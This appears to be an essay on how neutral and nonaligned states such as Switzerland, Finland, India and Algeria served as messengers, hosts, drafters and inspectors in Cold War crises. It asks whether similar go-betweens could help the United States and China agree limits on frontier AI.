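# Neutral and nonaligned states as mediators, and what is lost when they join blocs

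## Neutrality, nonalignment and the jobs of a go-between

A neutral state stays out of other countries' wars, and in peacetime it avoids military alliances that could draw it into one. A nonaligned state refuses to join either camp in a contest between great powers but keeps the right to take positions on the issues that divide them. During the Cold War, roughly 1947 to 1991, states of both kinds stood outside the American-led and Soviet-led alliances, and some passed messages between the two sides, provided conference halls, proposed wording and supplied scientists. Historians and former diplomats still disagree about how much this work mattered.

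Artificial intelligence has brought the question back. American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and most other countries depend on those two powers for models or for the specialised chips that train and run them. If Washington and Beijing want to agree limits on such systems, they may need a third party to host the talks, or to check claims about models that neither will let the other inspect. The obvious candidates are states that deal with both. But those states also want chips, and suppliers can attach conditions to sales, so a country may gradually become part of one camp without signing an alliance. European neutrals faced a similar danger during the Cold War. Fischer, Aunesluoma and Makko write in *Neutrality and Nonalignment in World Politics during the Cold War* (2016) that most of them arranged their foreign trade to avoid any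 economic dependence that would stop them from remaining neutral in a war. Such dependence is much harder to avoid with advanced chips, which only a handful of firms can make.

### Neutral by law, by choice and under pressure

Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state must keep out of the fighting, give neither side military support and deny both the use of its territory. In return, the warring states must leave that territory alone. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality* (2026), these duties apply only to wars between states, not to civil wars or to military operations that the UN Security Council authorises. Anything else a state does to make its neutrality credible is part of its policy of neutrality, which rests on custom and which each government largely defines for itself. During the Cold War, that policy consistently ruled out peacetime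 alliances and foreign bases.

Switzerland's neutrality has the firmest legal footing. The great powers recognised it as permanent in 1815, and the Swiss constitution has mentioned it since 1848, though as a means to independence and security rather than a purpose of the state. The Swiss still argue about the policy. In September 2026, about 70 per cent of voters rejected an initiative that would have confined most security cooperation to cases of actual or imminent attack on Switzerland, and would have forbidden sanctions against states at war unless the United Nations had adopted them first. Switzerland can therefore go on imposing sanctions and still be neutral in law, but its usefulness as a go-between depends on whether the target of the sanctions still regards it as neutral.

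Austria became neutral in 1955 in exchange for the withdrawal of four occupying armies. In April an Austrian delegation signed a memorandum in Moscow that bound the country to permanent neutrality "in the manner practised by Switzerland", as quoted in Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*. The State Treaty of 15 May then restored Austrian independence. On 26 October parliament passed a constitutional law, reproduced in ICL's *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), in which Austria declares its neutrality "of her own free will", although the Soviet Union had insisted on the April commitment before it would sign the treaty.

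Austria also left the Swiss model by joining the United Nations that same year. Its legal bond to neutrality has since loosened. During the Cold War, the prevailing view was that Austria had notified other governments of its neutrality law and they had recognised it, which created a contract that Austria could not end alone. By 2003 the official position was that Austria could end it alone, as the Vienna professor Hanspeter Neuhold noted in *Neutrality and non-alignment in Europe today* (2003), edited by Ojanen.

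Sweden's neutrality rested on neither a treaty nor a law, so any government could in principle have dropped it. E-International Relations gives the country's Cold War formula as "non-alignment in peace aiming at neutrality in war", where "non-alignment" meant staying out of alliances. Sweden kept to this policy partly out of habit. Zander (2025) describes how Swedes came to frame neutrality less as a legal concept than as a mentality. Sweden also had a strategic reason, because the superpowers would believe in its neutrality only as long as it behaved predictably.

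Finland's position was the most awkward. It had fought the Soviet Union and lost, and in February 1948 Stalin proposed a treaty of friendship and support in his *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi*, pointing to those Hungary and Romania had already signed. President Paasikivi held out for a looser agreement. According to Country Studies, a US Library of Congress handbook series, the treaty of 6 April called for military cooperation only if Germany or a country allied with it tried to invade Finland or the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. *Finns Conclude Defence Pact with Russia*, preserved by Papers Past, reports that a Finnish spokesman told reporters that Finnish troops would fight only on Finnish soil and waters, and that the two governments would negotiate to decide whether a threat existed.

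This was a defence pact with one side, which seemed to rule out neutrality, but its preamble left room for it by mentioning Finland's wish to remain outside the conflicts of the great powers. According to Country Studies' *Neutrality*, Urho Kekkonen, then prime minister and later president, argued in 1952 that the treaty presupposed a kind of neutrality. The Soviet Union closed its base near Helsinki in 1955, and by the early 1960s both East and West recognised Finland as neutral. Soviet pressure continued, however. The Finnish ambassador Hannu Himanen, writing in Ojanen's volume, concedes that equal distance from the two sides "did not come naturally" and that Finland often anticipated Soviet reactions and acted to forestall them. In the same volume, the political scientist Raimo Väyrynen adds that Kekkonen's diaries show close cooperation with the KGB and with some Western intelligence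 agencies. As a go-between, Finland was probably both compromised and well connected.

None of these four countries was ideologically neutral. All were democracies with market economies and cultural ties to the West, but the Soviet Union still dealt with them. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, the American-led alliance.

### Nonaligned states and hedgers

Nonalignment grew out of decolonisation, and no body of law defines it. India gave it its first shape. Nehru told the US Congress in October 1949 that where freedom was under threat or aggression took place "we cannot be and shall not be neutral" (reprinted in *Nehru's Word*). In Washington again in 1956, he called his approach "positive and dynamic" and said that India tried to keep friendly relations with all countries, including those whose policies or governments it disliked (Nehru 1956, *Nehru on Nonalignment*). India could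 serve as a go-between because it had good relations with both sides, though its readiness to pass judgment could make it unwelcome.

The Non-Aligned Movement took form at a summit of 25 countries in Belgrade on 1–6 September 1961. A preparatory meeting earlier that year had set the conditions for membership, which Fischer and colleagues reproduce. A member should follow an independent foreign policy based on the coexistence of different political systems, or at least be moving towards one, and should consistently support movements of national independence. It must not belong to a multilateral military alliance concluded in the context of the great-power conflict. A bilateral military agreement with a great power was acceptable if the member had not "deliberately concluded" it in that context, which left much room for interpretation.

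The organisers also argued over whom to invite. Some wanted a small group united by anti-colonialism, while Nehru wanted a wider one that would discuss war and peace. According to Global South Studies' *Belgrade*, they compromised by sending eight additional invitations, but only Cyprus and Lebanon accepted in full. As the leaders gathered, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would resume nuclear tests. The National Committee for Sane Nuclear Policy, an American disarmament group, reports in its own *Belgrade* that Western editorial writers and cartoonists attacked the conference's response. A state that claims the right to judge both sides will also be criticised when it declines to judge.

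Hedging requires less commitment. A hedger keeps useful ties with both rivals so that it need not depend on either, and it may never announce a doctrine. Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, is a clear case, and Gaens describes it in *Looking back to the Helsinki Final Act* (2026). China and Russia are building a gas pipeline across the country while Japan's development agency expands its work there, and Mongolia courts the United States, India, South Korea and others as "third neighbours". It limits its security cooperation to areas like peacekeeping and disaster relief. It also advertises itself as a neutral place where the great powers can negotiate, so hedging and neutrality overlap in practice. The difference is that a hedger can drift into one camp through a series of contracts without breaking the kind of public commitment that binds a neutral state.

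### Four jobs

Diplomats distinguish good offices, where a third party helps rivals talk without proposing terms, from mediation, where it passes on information, suggests text or applies pressure to get them to agree. Dividing a go-between's work by task is more useful for understanding what a neutral state is good for.

Carrying messages is the simplest job of a go-between. After the United States broke off relations with Iran in 1980, Switzerland became its protecting power there. Swiss diplomats looked after American interests in Tehran and could pass notes between the two governments, which had no embassies in each other's countries. A messenger needs a working contact in both capitals and a reputation for relaying messages accurately.

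A host gives rivals a place to meet. Helsinki hosted some of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated ceilings on long-range nuclear weapons. The host must be able to admit both delegations and keep them safe, though it doesn't need to know anything about the weapons under discussion. Neither side should lose face by attending.

Drafting requires more understanding of the dispute. The drafter has to know what each side cannot accept, and must have enough standing that both will read the text. By late 1952 the talks to end the Korean War had stalled over what to do with prisoners of war. India proposed a commission of neutral nations to resolve the issue, and the UN General Assembly accepted the idea on 3 December. India later headed the commission and provided guards for the exchange, as NewsClick's *NAM and Nehru's Principled Stand*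 relates.

Testing differs from a go-between's other jobs because it is technical work. From the early 1970s Finnish scientists developed methods of detecting chemical weapons, and from the middle of the decade they worked on a worldwide system of seismic stations, which can detect underground nuclear explosions. Testers need skill, equipment and independence from anyone with a stake in the result, but they don't need warm relations with either government, because a laboratory can analyse a sample without any contact with diplomats.

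Joining an alliance should therefore not damage all four jobs equally. Neuhold points out that Norway, a NATO member, took part in peace efforts in the Middle East and Sri Lanka, and that the organisation that monitors the ban on chemical weapons is based in The Hague, in another NATO country. The Norwegian examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because NATO was not a party to either conflict. The Hague is a better example because Russia and the United States both belong to the chemical weapons organisation, and both accepted a headquarters in a NATO country.

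### Who else could have done it?

Rivals tend to look for a host once they already want to talk, so a neutral state can host the signing of an agreement, and its diplomat can even write a sentence of the text, without having much to do with the result. A go-between's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the next best arrangement, which might be direct talks, an ally of one side, another neutral, the United Nations or an automatic measuring instrument. Without the go-between, the rivals might have reached no agreement, or they might have reached one three months later or with a weaker clause.

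India's draft on the Korean prisoners shows how hard it is to establish the difference. NewsClick quotes the historian Yuri Nasenko, formerly a professor in Moscow, who credits the draft with leading the talks out of an impasse. The draft did form the basis of the eventual agreement on prisoners. But more than seven months passed between the UN vote and the truce of 27 July 1953, and Stalin died in between. The draft and his death could each have moved the communist side, and the sequence of events alone isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

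Several experts on the European record are sceptical. Neuhold, himself from a neutral country, thought the neutrals' role as hosts and mediators "was never as important as they tended to believe". The Swiss historian Thomas Bürgisser says in Swissinfo's *50 years of the Helsinki Accords* that the success of the European security conference of the 1970s depended above all on the two blocs' willingness to compromise. *Neutrality and Neutralism in the Global Cold War* explicitly does not argue that the small European neutrals were hugely influential, and notes that Austria and Finland could practise neutrality partly because they were such minor players.

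These are good reasons for caution, but they aren't conclusive. Although the blocs had to be willing, they may also have needed help. Adam Rotfeld, a member of the Polish delegation with no Swiss reputation to protect, told Swissinfo that Switzerland played a "leading role" among the neutral and nonaligned states at the conference. Substitutes were also not always available. Gaens notes that Austria declined to host such a conference between 1966 and 1968, before Finland volunteered in 1969, mainly to ease Soviet pressure on its neutrality.

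Assessing neutral states one at a time can also understate their value as a group. If Helsinki had refused, perhaps Geneva or Vienna would have stepped in, which would suggest that Finland contributed little. The same reasoning makes every other neutral look dispensable, even if the rivals could not have managed without the group. The group is what matters when assessing the effect of blocs, because bloc formation could remove many candidates at once.

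Archives, formal models and statistical studies are useful for different questions about mediation. Archives sometimes show whether the rivals asked for the go-between, what they did with its message, and which other channels were open at the time. This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers one case at a time, and the neutral state's own files are likely to present its role too favorably. Formal models treat bargaining as a game between players with stated aims and information. They can show when a third party could change the outcome and whether it must be impartial to do so, but not how often real disputes meet those conditions. Statistical studies compare many disputes, with and without mediators of various kinds, but their results can be biased by which conflicts mediators enter. Mediation will look less effective than it is if mediators mostly enter the hardest conflicts,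 and more effective than it is if they mostly enter conflicts that are ready to end.

Researchers can also compare a single state's mediation before and after it took sides. The country's skills and geography stay roughly the same, but international conditions usually change. Finland joined NATO because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the same invasion removed much of the demand for Finnish bridge-building, so a decline in Finnish mediation after that date has at least two possible causes. In AI diplomacy, the record is short and governments keep much of it closed. Researchers can use it to establish who has convened or tested anything so far, but it is hard to tell from it whether somebody else would otherwise have done so.

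## Go-betweens in Cold War crises, from Korea to Tehran

### A formula for the Korean prisoners

Barnes argues in *Ending the Korean War* that the truce needed both Stalin's death and the Indian draft. By early 1953 Moscow and Washington each had new leaders who wanted to stop fighting, but they still had to settle what to do with prisoners who refused to go home. About 47,000 Chinese and North Koreans held by the UN Command, the American-led force in Korea, had said they would violently resist repatriation. The Truman administration wanted to let them choose, but the communist negotiators replied that the Geneva Convention required both sides to return everyone. Neither side felt able to back down, and in the autumn of 1952 the UN team suspended the talks.

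V. K. Krishna Menon, Nehru's spokesman on Korea at the United Nations, proposed that after the ceasefire a commission take custody of the prisoners who refused to go home. Its members would be Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, with an umpire to break ties. Officials from the prisoners' home countries would have ninety days (later sixty) to persuade them to return. If some still refused, a political conference on Korea would discuss their fate, and if the conference could not decide, the United Nations would. The plan ruled out forced repatriation without requiring China to concede at the outset that its soldiers could defect.

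Washington disliked the plan. According to minutes at the Truman Library, the American side objected that holding the men indefinitely amounted to forcible repatriation, because after several years they would probably break down and ask to go home. American diplomats also tried to bypass Menon by asking the embassy, in a telegram of 24 November 1952 published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, to persuade Nehru to add a deadline after which a UN agency would take charge of the remaining prisoners. The same day, the Soviet foreign minister denounced the Indian draft. According to Barnes, Secretary of State Dean Acheson then came to support it, largely because he now believed the communists would never accept it.

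China and North Korea at first rejected the Indian resolution. But after Stalin died, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai accepted that some prisoners might not want to return, and the communist negotiators proposed a five-country commission that included India. The Americans countered by demanding the immediate release of all Koreans who refused repatriation, which angered their allies, Britain above all. Washington then offered terms almost identical to those of the Indian resolution, and the communists accepted within days.

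Other countries could also have supplied this idea. Mexico and Peru both tabled plans in 1952. Peru wanted to send the prisoners to a neutral country until somebody found a solution, and Zhou's first offer in 1953 looked more like that than like Menon's draft. British diplomats had also helped Menon with the wording. But India had diplomatic relations with Beijing, and Menon could tell other delegations that the Chinese might accept a commission. He also won over enough American allies that Acheson could not outvote him. *Between the blocs*, an article on India's role, concludes in its 2013 abstract that the United States dominated the United Nations throughout the war but that India could sometimes constrain it. Without India, the two sides would probably still have agreed on some kind of neutral custody, but Washington would have been freer to hold out for better terms.

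### Two neutral commissions

India then had to run the scheme. It chaired the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, whose other members were the four countries Menon had named, and sent troops to guard the camps. The United Nations' *Reports of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission* (1954) record that the UN Command handed over 22,604 prisoners in September 1953 and the communist side handed over 359. The total would have been much higher if the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, had not released about 27,000 Korean prisoners before the armistice to stop anyone from sending them north.

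The prisoners in the southern camp arrived in organised groups whose leaders used violence against anyone who wanted to go home. The commission voted down a Czechoslovak proposal to break up these groups, and only a small proportion of the prisoners heard the promised explanations from their home governments. Of the 22,604 prisoners, 628, or just under 3 per cent, returned to communist control, according to US Army figures reproduced by Korean War Online. Another 86 left for India with the Indian troops.

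The commission's members disagreed about what this result meant. India, Poland and Czechoslovakia concluded that a prisoner who wanted repatriation had to seek it "in fear of his life", and that nobody could lawfully give the remaining men civilian status until the political conference had met. Sweden and Switzerland thought the prisoners had had enough chances to apply and that the armistice terms required their release. The conference had still not met in January 1954, when the Indian chairman handed 21,805 men back to the UN Command over Polish and Czechoslovak objections. The Command freed them two days later, in defiance of the majority's ruling. Both commands protested India's decision. The scheme largely failed to establish what the prisoners wanted, but it let both sides sign a truce without settling the question themselves. For that they needed a chairman whom neither could dismiss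 as the other's nominee.

A second body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, had no such chairman. Its job was to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new weapons. Paragraph 37 of the armistice, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1953), defines neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". Under this definition, the UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. Each of the twenty inspection teams was also split evenly between the two sides' nominees.

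*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) describes how the inspections worked in practice. Inspectors in the North had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. At Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, a Swedish-led inspection of a railway station found boxes of apples. When the UN Command alleged that the North had smuggled in jet fighters in containers, the Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the inspection. The team found no containers, the air base commander refused to show his flight log, and the four countries could not agree on a report.

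When the Americans suspended inspections in June 1956, they blamed the North and its two nominees, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and claimed to have cooperated fully themselves. *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023) undercuts that claim. Real headed the Swiss delegation in 1956, and his report stayed in the Swiss archives until its recent publication. In it he complained of "massive" restrictions in the South, where the UN Command wanted inspectors to look down from helicopters instead of checking cargo on the ground. He also noted that most accusations against the Poles and Czechoslovaks concerned events before the summer of 1955. A Swiss official had little reason to invent failings on the side that had nominated his country, so this is fairly strong evidence that both sides obstructed the commission.

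Jonsson reports that some American critics thought the commission worse than useless, because it could not stop the North from rearming but did inhibit the American response. Any inspector with better access to one side than the other faces this serious problem. Even so, both Koreas wanted the commission to stay after it had stopped inspecting, as a sign that the armistice still held. North Korea pushed out the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995, after communist rule had ended in both countries, which suggests it had valued them as allies rather than as neutrals.

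### The casting vote in Indochina

Negotiators at the conference that ended France's war in Indochina in July 1954 tried to avoid the even split of the Korean commission. The Western powers refused to accept another commission on that model, and after weeks of argument Zhou Enlai proposed one with three members. India would chair it, with Canada, a NATO member, on one side and Poland on the other. Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia each got a separate commission of this kind.

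India's vote could settle ordinary disputes, but the Vietnamese ceasefire agreement required unanimity on violations that might restart the war, so Canada and Poland could each block a decision on such violations. The commission also had no force of its own. If one party ignored a recommendation, the commission could only inform the governments that had attended the conference, which themselves disagreed about Vietnam. South Vietnam had not signed the agreement and did not consider itself bound by it.

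In its first year the commission helped to supervise the separation of the two armies, which both sides wanted. It could do nothing when the national elections due in 1956 were not held. In June 1962 India and Canada found, over Poland's dissent, that North Vietnam was sending armed men and supplies into the South. The commission's report also found that American military aid to the South broke the agreement. The findings were reasonable, but neither side changed course. A different chairman would hardly have done better, since India had no means to make the parties comply.

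The commission gave its members a reason to visit both halves of Vietnam. In 1964 and 1965 its Canadian member, Blair Seaborn, used these trips to deliver American messages to Hanoi. The messages led to no agreement, but Hanoi was willing to receive them from a NATO country's diplomat.

### U Thant and the missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had embassies in each other's capitals, and their leaders exchanged letters throughout the Cuban missile crisis. But coded letters took hours to arrive, and each leader would look weak if he backed down first. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade to keep more weapons from reaching Cuba. It would begin two days later, and Soviet ships were already at sea.

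According to *Unsung Mediator*, a group of smaller, newer and neutral UN members, organised by Cyprus's representative, asked Acting Secretary-General U Thant to intervene. Thant was a Burmese diplomat, but he acted as an international official, not as the envoy of a nonaligned state. His case is therefore only indirect evidence about nonaligned governments, through their appeal to him and the superpowers' willingness to accept someone from a nonaligned country in his post.

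On 24 October Thant asked both leaders for a pause of two to three weeks, in which the Soviet Union would stop shipping arms and the United States would suspend the blockade. Khrushchev agreed, but Kennedy did not, because Soviet crews could have kept preparing the missiles already in Cuba. Many of Kennedy's advisers derided the proposal, but Dorn and Pauk (2009) report in *Unsung Mediator* that Kennedy asked Thant to send another message. The next day Thant asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the blockade line briefly and asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation with them, and both agreed.

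On 23 October, a day before Thant wrote to anyone, the Soviet leadership ordered most of the ships carrying arms to turn back. Thant's admirers have still made large claims for his messages. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told a Senate committee in March 1963 that Thant's intervention "led to the diversion of the Soviet ships", as quoted in *Unsung Mediator*. The dates don't support Stevenson's claim, but he may well have believed it, because historians could establish when the order was given only after Soviet records became available.

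*Between the superpowers in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dorn and Pauk, 2012) makes the narrower and more defensible argument that Kennedy knew how to use an intermediary to give Khrushchev an honourable way out. Some Soviet ships were still sailing towards Cuba on 25 October, and Thant's second message let Khrushchev hold them back at the request of the United Nations instead of under threat from the US Navy. That probably lowered the risk of a clash at sea during the next two or three days, though it did not remove the missiles.

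Kennedy and Khrushchev settled that themselves. On 26 October Khrushchev suggested in a private letter that he could withdraw the weapons in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. A day later he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first offer in writing, and his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador in private that the Jupiters would go too, provided Moscow kept quiet about it. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. Dorn and Pauk point out that Thant had also pressed for the non-invasion promise, and he may have made it easier to offer. But Cuba's fear of invasion was well known after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, so Khrushchev hardly needed Thant to give him the idea.

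Kennedy thought he might need Thant for the harder part of the bargain, a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that the president had prepared a statement proposing the exchange. Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, was to give it to Thant on a signal from Washington, and Thant would then present it as his own. Kennedy could have accepted a UN proposal more easily than a Soviet demand. He never sent the signal, but the plan is good evidence that a go-between could have helped an American president, as well as a Soviet leader, to retreat.

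During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had no diplomatic relations with Fidel Castro's government but could reach him through Switzerland and Brazil. Switzerland had represented American interests in Havana since 1961, and its ambassador could deliver messages to the Cuban government. Brazil, which belonged to the inter-American defence treaty but kept an embassy in Havana, agreed to urge Castro to give up the missiles in return for the prospect of better relations with the United States. Its envoy arrived on 29 October, a day after Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Neither channel could have produced the main agreement, because the Soviet Union controlled the weapons.

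Thant failed at his last task, verification. Khrushchev had agreed to UN inspections on Cuban soil, but Castro refused to allow them when Thant flew to Havana at the end of October. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American ships and aircraft could count them. This direct observation replaced neutral inspection within about two weeks, but it worked only because the missiles were large and had to leave by sea.

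### Algeria, Switzerland and the hostages in Tehran

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's leaders refused to negotiate for most of the next year. Without direct communication, the Carter administration had to rely on official and unofficial intermediaries (Office of the Historian, 2020). A UN commission visited Tehran early in 1980 but left without seeing the hostages. The first serious opening came in September, when West Germany, a NATO member, arranged a meeting in Bonn between Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher and an Iranian official related by marriage to Ayatollah Khomeini's family. Iraq invaded Iran a few days later. In November, after Iran's parliament had set conditions for releasing the hostages, Iran chose to negotiate through Algeria.

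The Algerian team suited the job. NESA Center's *40 Years Later* lists Algeria's ambassadors in Tehran and Washington, the head of its central bank and its foreign minister, who led the negotiations. They began work on 10 November and travelled between the two governments. A banker was essential because the dispute was largely about money. Washington had frozen Iranian assets, American companies had claims against Iran, and Iran wanted the former Shah's wealth. In December Iran demanded a $24 billion deposit, according to ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis Diplomatic Drama and Legal Innovation* (2022), which draws on the recollections of State Department lawyer Mark Feldman. President Carter decided to ignore impossible demands, summoned the Algerians to Washington to consult and sent Christopher to Algiers.

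The final agreement, the Algiers Accords of January 1981, solved two problems that the rivals could not easily have solved between themselves. Iran did not want to sign a treaty with the United States, so Algeria issued two declarations and each government accepted them separately. In the text reproduced in Schlager Group's *Algiers Accords* (1981), the first declaration opens by stating that both governments had asked Algeria to serve as an intermediary. The second problem was who would move first. If Iran released the hostages, Washington might keep the money, and if Washington paid, Iran might keep the hostages. The United States therefore transferred roughly eight billion dollars to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The bank would release the money once Algeria certified that all 52 Americans had left Iran. They left on 20 January, just after Ronald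 Reagan succeeded Carter.

Algeria also had an interest in seeing the agreements kept, because its name was on the declarations and a broken promise would have damaged its standing in Tehran. When a State Department spokesman said the new administration would study the agreements before committing itself to them, the Algerian government asked for an explanation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*.

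Another government could have done parts of this work. West Germany had already brought the two sides together, and a British bank held the money. Iran also had reasons to settle apart from Algeria's mediation, including the war with Iraq and the risk of worse terms from Reagan. But Iran's leaders had to defend the deal at home, and a declaration from a Muslim country with a revolutionary past was easier to accept than one from an American ally. A former ABC journalist who watched the talks in Algiers calls Algeria's work a model for hostage diplomacy in the Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis*. But Algeria worked under better conditions than most mediators, since by then both sides wanted to finish and the United States held assets that Iran needed.

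Switzerland served as the American protecting power in Tehran from 1980 but did not negotiate the hostages' release. Protecting powers are most useful over long periods, because somebody has to issue documents, visit prisoners and maintain communication even when there is nothing to negotiate. Switzerland did much of this work during the Cold War, and in 1973 it held 24 mandates at once.

A protecting power need not be neutral. Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, represented Cuba in Washington for most of the time that Switzerland represented the United States in Havana. Algeria represented Iran in Washington during the 1980s. A country can choose a friend to protect its interests, but the arrangement fails if the host government refuses, as Russia did in 2022 when Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine in Moscow.

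### Appeals that changed little

Nonaligned leaders also tried to mediate without an invitation. The Belgrade conference met in September 1961, three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and sent identical letters to Kennedy and Khrushchev urging them to negotiate. Sukarno of Indonesia and Modibo Keïta of Mali took one to Washington, while Nehru and Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah took the other to Moscow. Both superpowers replied that they favoured talks, but neither changed its terms.

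The envoys had little to offer. Kennedy and Khrushchev had met in Vienna in June and could contact each other without help, and the letters contained no plan for Berlin. The American and Soviet foreign ministers began talks later that month, but they would probably have met at the UN General Assembly anyway. In late October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin checkpoint, then pulled back, apparently after a private exchange between the two leaders. Nonaligned governments had more influence in the test ban talks, where they took part and could propose text.

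The Colombo powers proposed a settlement to the 1962 border war between China and India but could not get both sides to accept the same version of it. The two countries had fought in the Himalayas in October and November, and China had then declared a ceasefire and announced that it would pull back. Ceylon, Burma, Cambodia, Indonesia, Ghana and Egypt met in Colombo in December to turn the ceasefire into a negotiated settlement. (An earlier group of Asian states with the same name had included India.) They proposed that Chinese forces withdraw twenty kilometres in the western sector while Indian forces stayed where they were, and that civilian posts from both countries administer the vacated strip.

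Sirimavo Bandaranaike, Ceylon's prime minister, took the proposals to Beijing and New Delhi. India accepted them in full once the six clarified some points. China accepted them only in principle and objected to letting India set up posts in the strip. India would not negotiate until China accepted everything, so the talks never began. China held the ground it cared most about and had already stopped fighting on its own terms, so the mediators could offer nothing it urgently wanted. They had no money, aid or threats to change that. A great power might have had more leverage, but India was by then receiving American and British arms and China had fallen out with Moscow, so it is hard to name one that both sides would have accepted.

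### What diplomatic archives can settle

Archives can settle questions of timing, such as whether Thant turned back the first Soviet ships, but they are less reliable on whether a message arrived. In May 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, hinted to Nehru that the United States would escalate the Korean War if the communists rejected its terms, and he assumed that Nehru would tell Beijing. Barnes reports that the Indian government denied passing this on. Although American files can establish what Dulles meant to convey, they cannot show whether the message reached Mao.

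Motives are even harder to establish. Barnes relies heavily on American, British, Canadian and UN records, which are very good evidence of why Washington gave way to its allies. His account of the communist side rests more on public statements and the order of events, so the Indian resolution's effect on Beijing is less certain than its effect on Washington.

Governments also hide the concessions that matter most. Kennedy's officials concealed the promise to remove missiles from Turkey for years, so writers who didn't know of it were likely to give too much credit to American firmness or to the UN. Something similar may be true of Tehran. The American document volume released in 2020 stops in September 1980 and leaves the accords to a later volume, according to the Office of the Historian. Much of the available account of Algeria's ten weeks of mediation therefore comes from participants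 and observers, most of whom have reason to remember it fondly.

There are few documents like Kennedy's unused plan for Thant, which records what he meant to do if direct talks failed. Historians also write mostly about crises that became famous. Quiet messages that prevented a crisis, and many offers of help that rivals politely ignored, may have left no files that anyone thought to look for.

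## Hosting and drafting at the European security talks

The American files on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks are unusually detailed about why the two superpowers met where they did. They suggest that the hosts had little influence on the choice of location and even less on the result. The European security conference that followed is a better case for neutral states as mediators, because they wrote some of the text as well as hosting.

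### Seven sessions in two cities

In June 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington was flexible about the site of the talks. Geneva was busy with other meetings, so Rogers mentioned Vienna and Helsinki. Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American delegation, then ranked Helsinki last, behind Washington and Moscow, Vienna, and Geneva. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes his memoirs, in which he complains of the Finnish winter and the many Soviet agents in the country. But Rogers had offered the Soviets a choice, and he felt bound by it when they picked Helsinki.

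Finland did not campaign for the talks. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969), its foreign minister told Rogers in September 1969 that Finland would be pleased to host them if both powers wanted it to. President Nixon preferred Vienna. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Dobrynin told him in October that the site made little difference to Moscow and the talks could begin in Helsinki and move to Vienna. By December the Soviet delegation seemed to be insisting on Helsinki again. Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to remind Dobrynin that "we gave in on Helsinki and why not Vienna", according to a note to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The first session ran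 in Helsinki from 17 November to 22 December 1969, the second opened in Vienna in April 1970, and the delegations then alternated between the two cities until May 1972.

The hosts provided security, ceremony and a city where both sides already had an embassy. Tal's *SALT Begins* describes the first session opening in the Finnish state banquet hall, but the delegations agreed to keep the talks secret and held most working meetings in their own embassies. They settled on Geneva for the later rounds of arms talks because moving around had become a "logistic headache", as one American negotiator put it in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*. Neutral ground was probably convenient rather than necessary, since Smith's first choice was to meet in the rivals' own capitals.

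The main deadlock was over what to limit, as Moscow wanted to start with missile defences and Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles too. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked on this in private, and senior American national security officials did not know the talks existed, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). The formula, announced on 20 May 1971, was to concentrate on a treaty about defences while also agreeing some limits on offensive weapons. Nine days earlier, Kissinger had complained to Dobrynin that the Soviet negotiator in Vienna was discussing the main lines of this proposal with Smith, who had never heard of it, according to the Office of the Historian. When Smith learned of the deal, he warned that NATO's council would react badly to how it was reached (Smith, in *Memorandum of Conversation*).

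Kissinger made a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements there in May. The delegations in Helsinki and Vienna drafted much of the treaty language, but the most important compromise came from a direct channel between Washington and Moscow that excluded the Austrian hosts and even the American delegation.

### Finland's invitation

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe grew out of Soviet proposals, made in 1954 and again in the 1960s, for a pan-European security meeting. Western governments suspected that Moscow mainly wanted them to endorse the post-war borders. Austria had refused to host such a meeting. On 5 May 1969 Finland sent a memorandum to every European government, the United States and Canada, offering to host the conference in Helsinki and suggesting that governments hold exploratory talks first.

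The Finnish foreign minister assured Rogers that the initiative was entirely Finland's own. Jaakko Iloniemi, who later led the Finnish team in Geneva, gives a less idealistic motive in *CSCE Testimonies* (Němcová 2013), a collection of delegates' recollections. Moscow was pressing Finland to recognise East Germany, which would have damaged Finland's relations with West Germany. While a European conference was in preparation, Finland could postpone the decision. Finland also wanted other countries to recognise its neutrality, which many in the West doubted. Iloniemi's account is fairly convincing because he had little to gain by admitting that his country's best-known diplomatic success started as a way to avoid a different problem.

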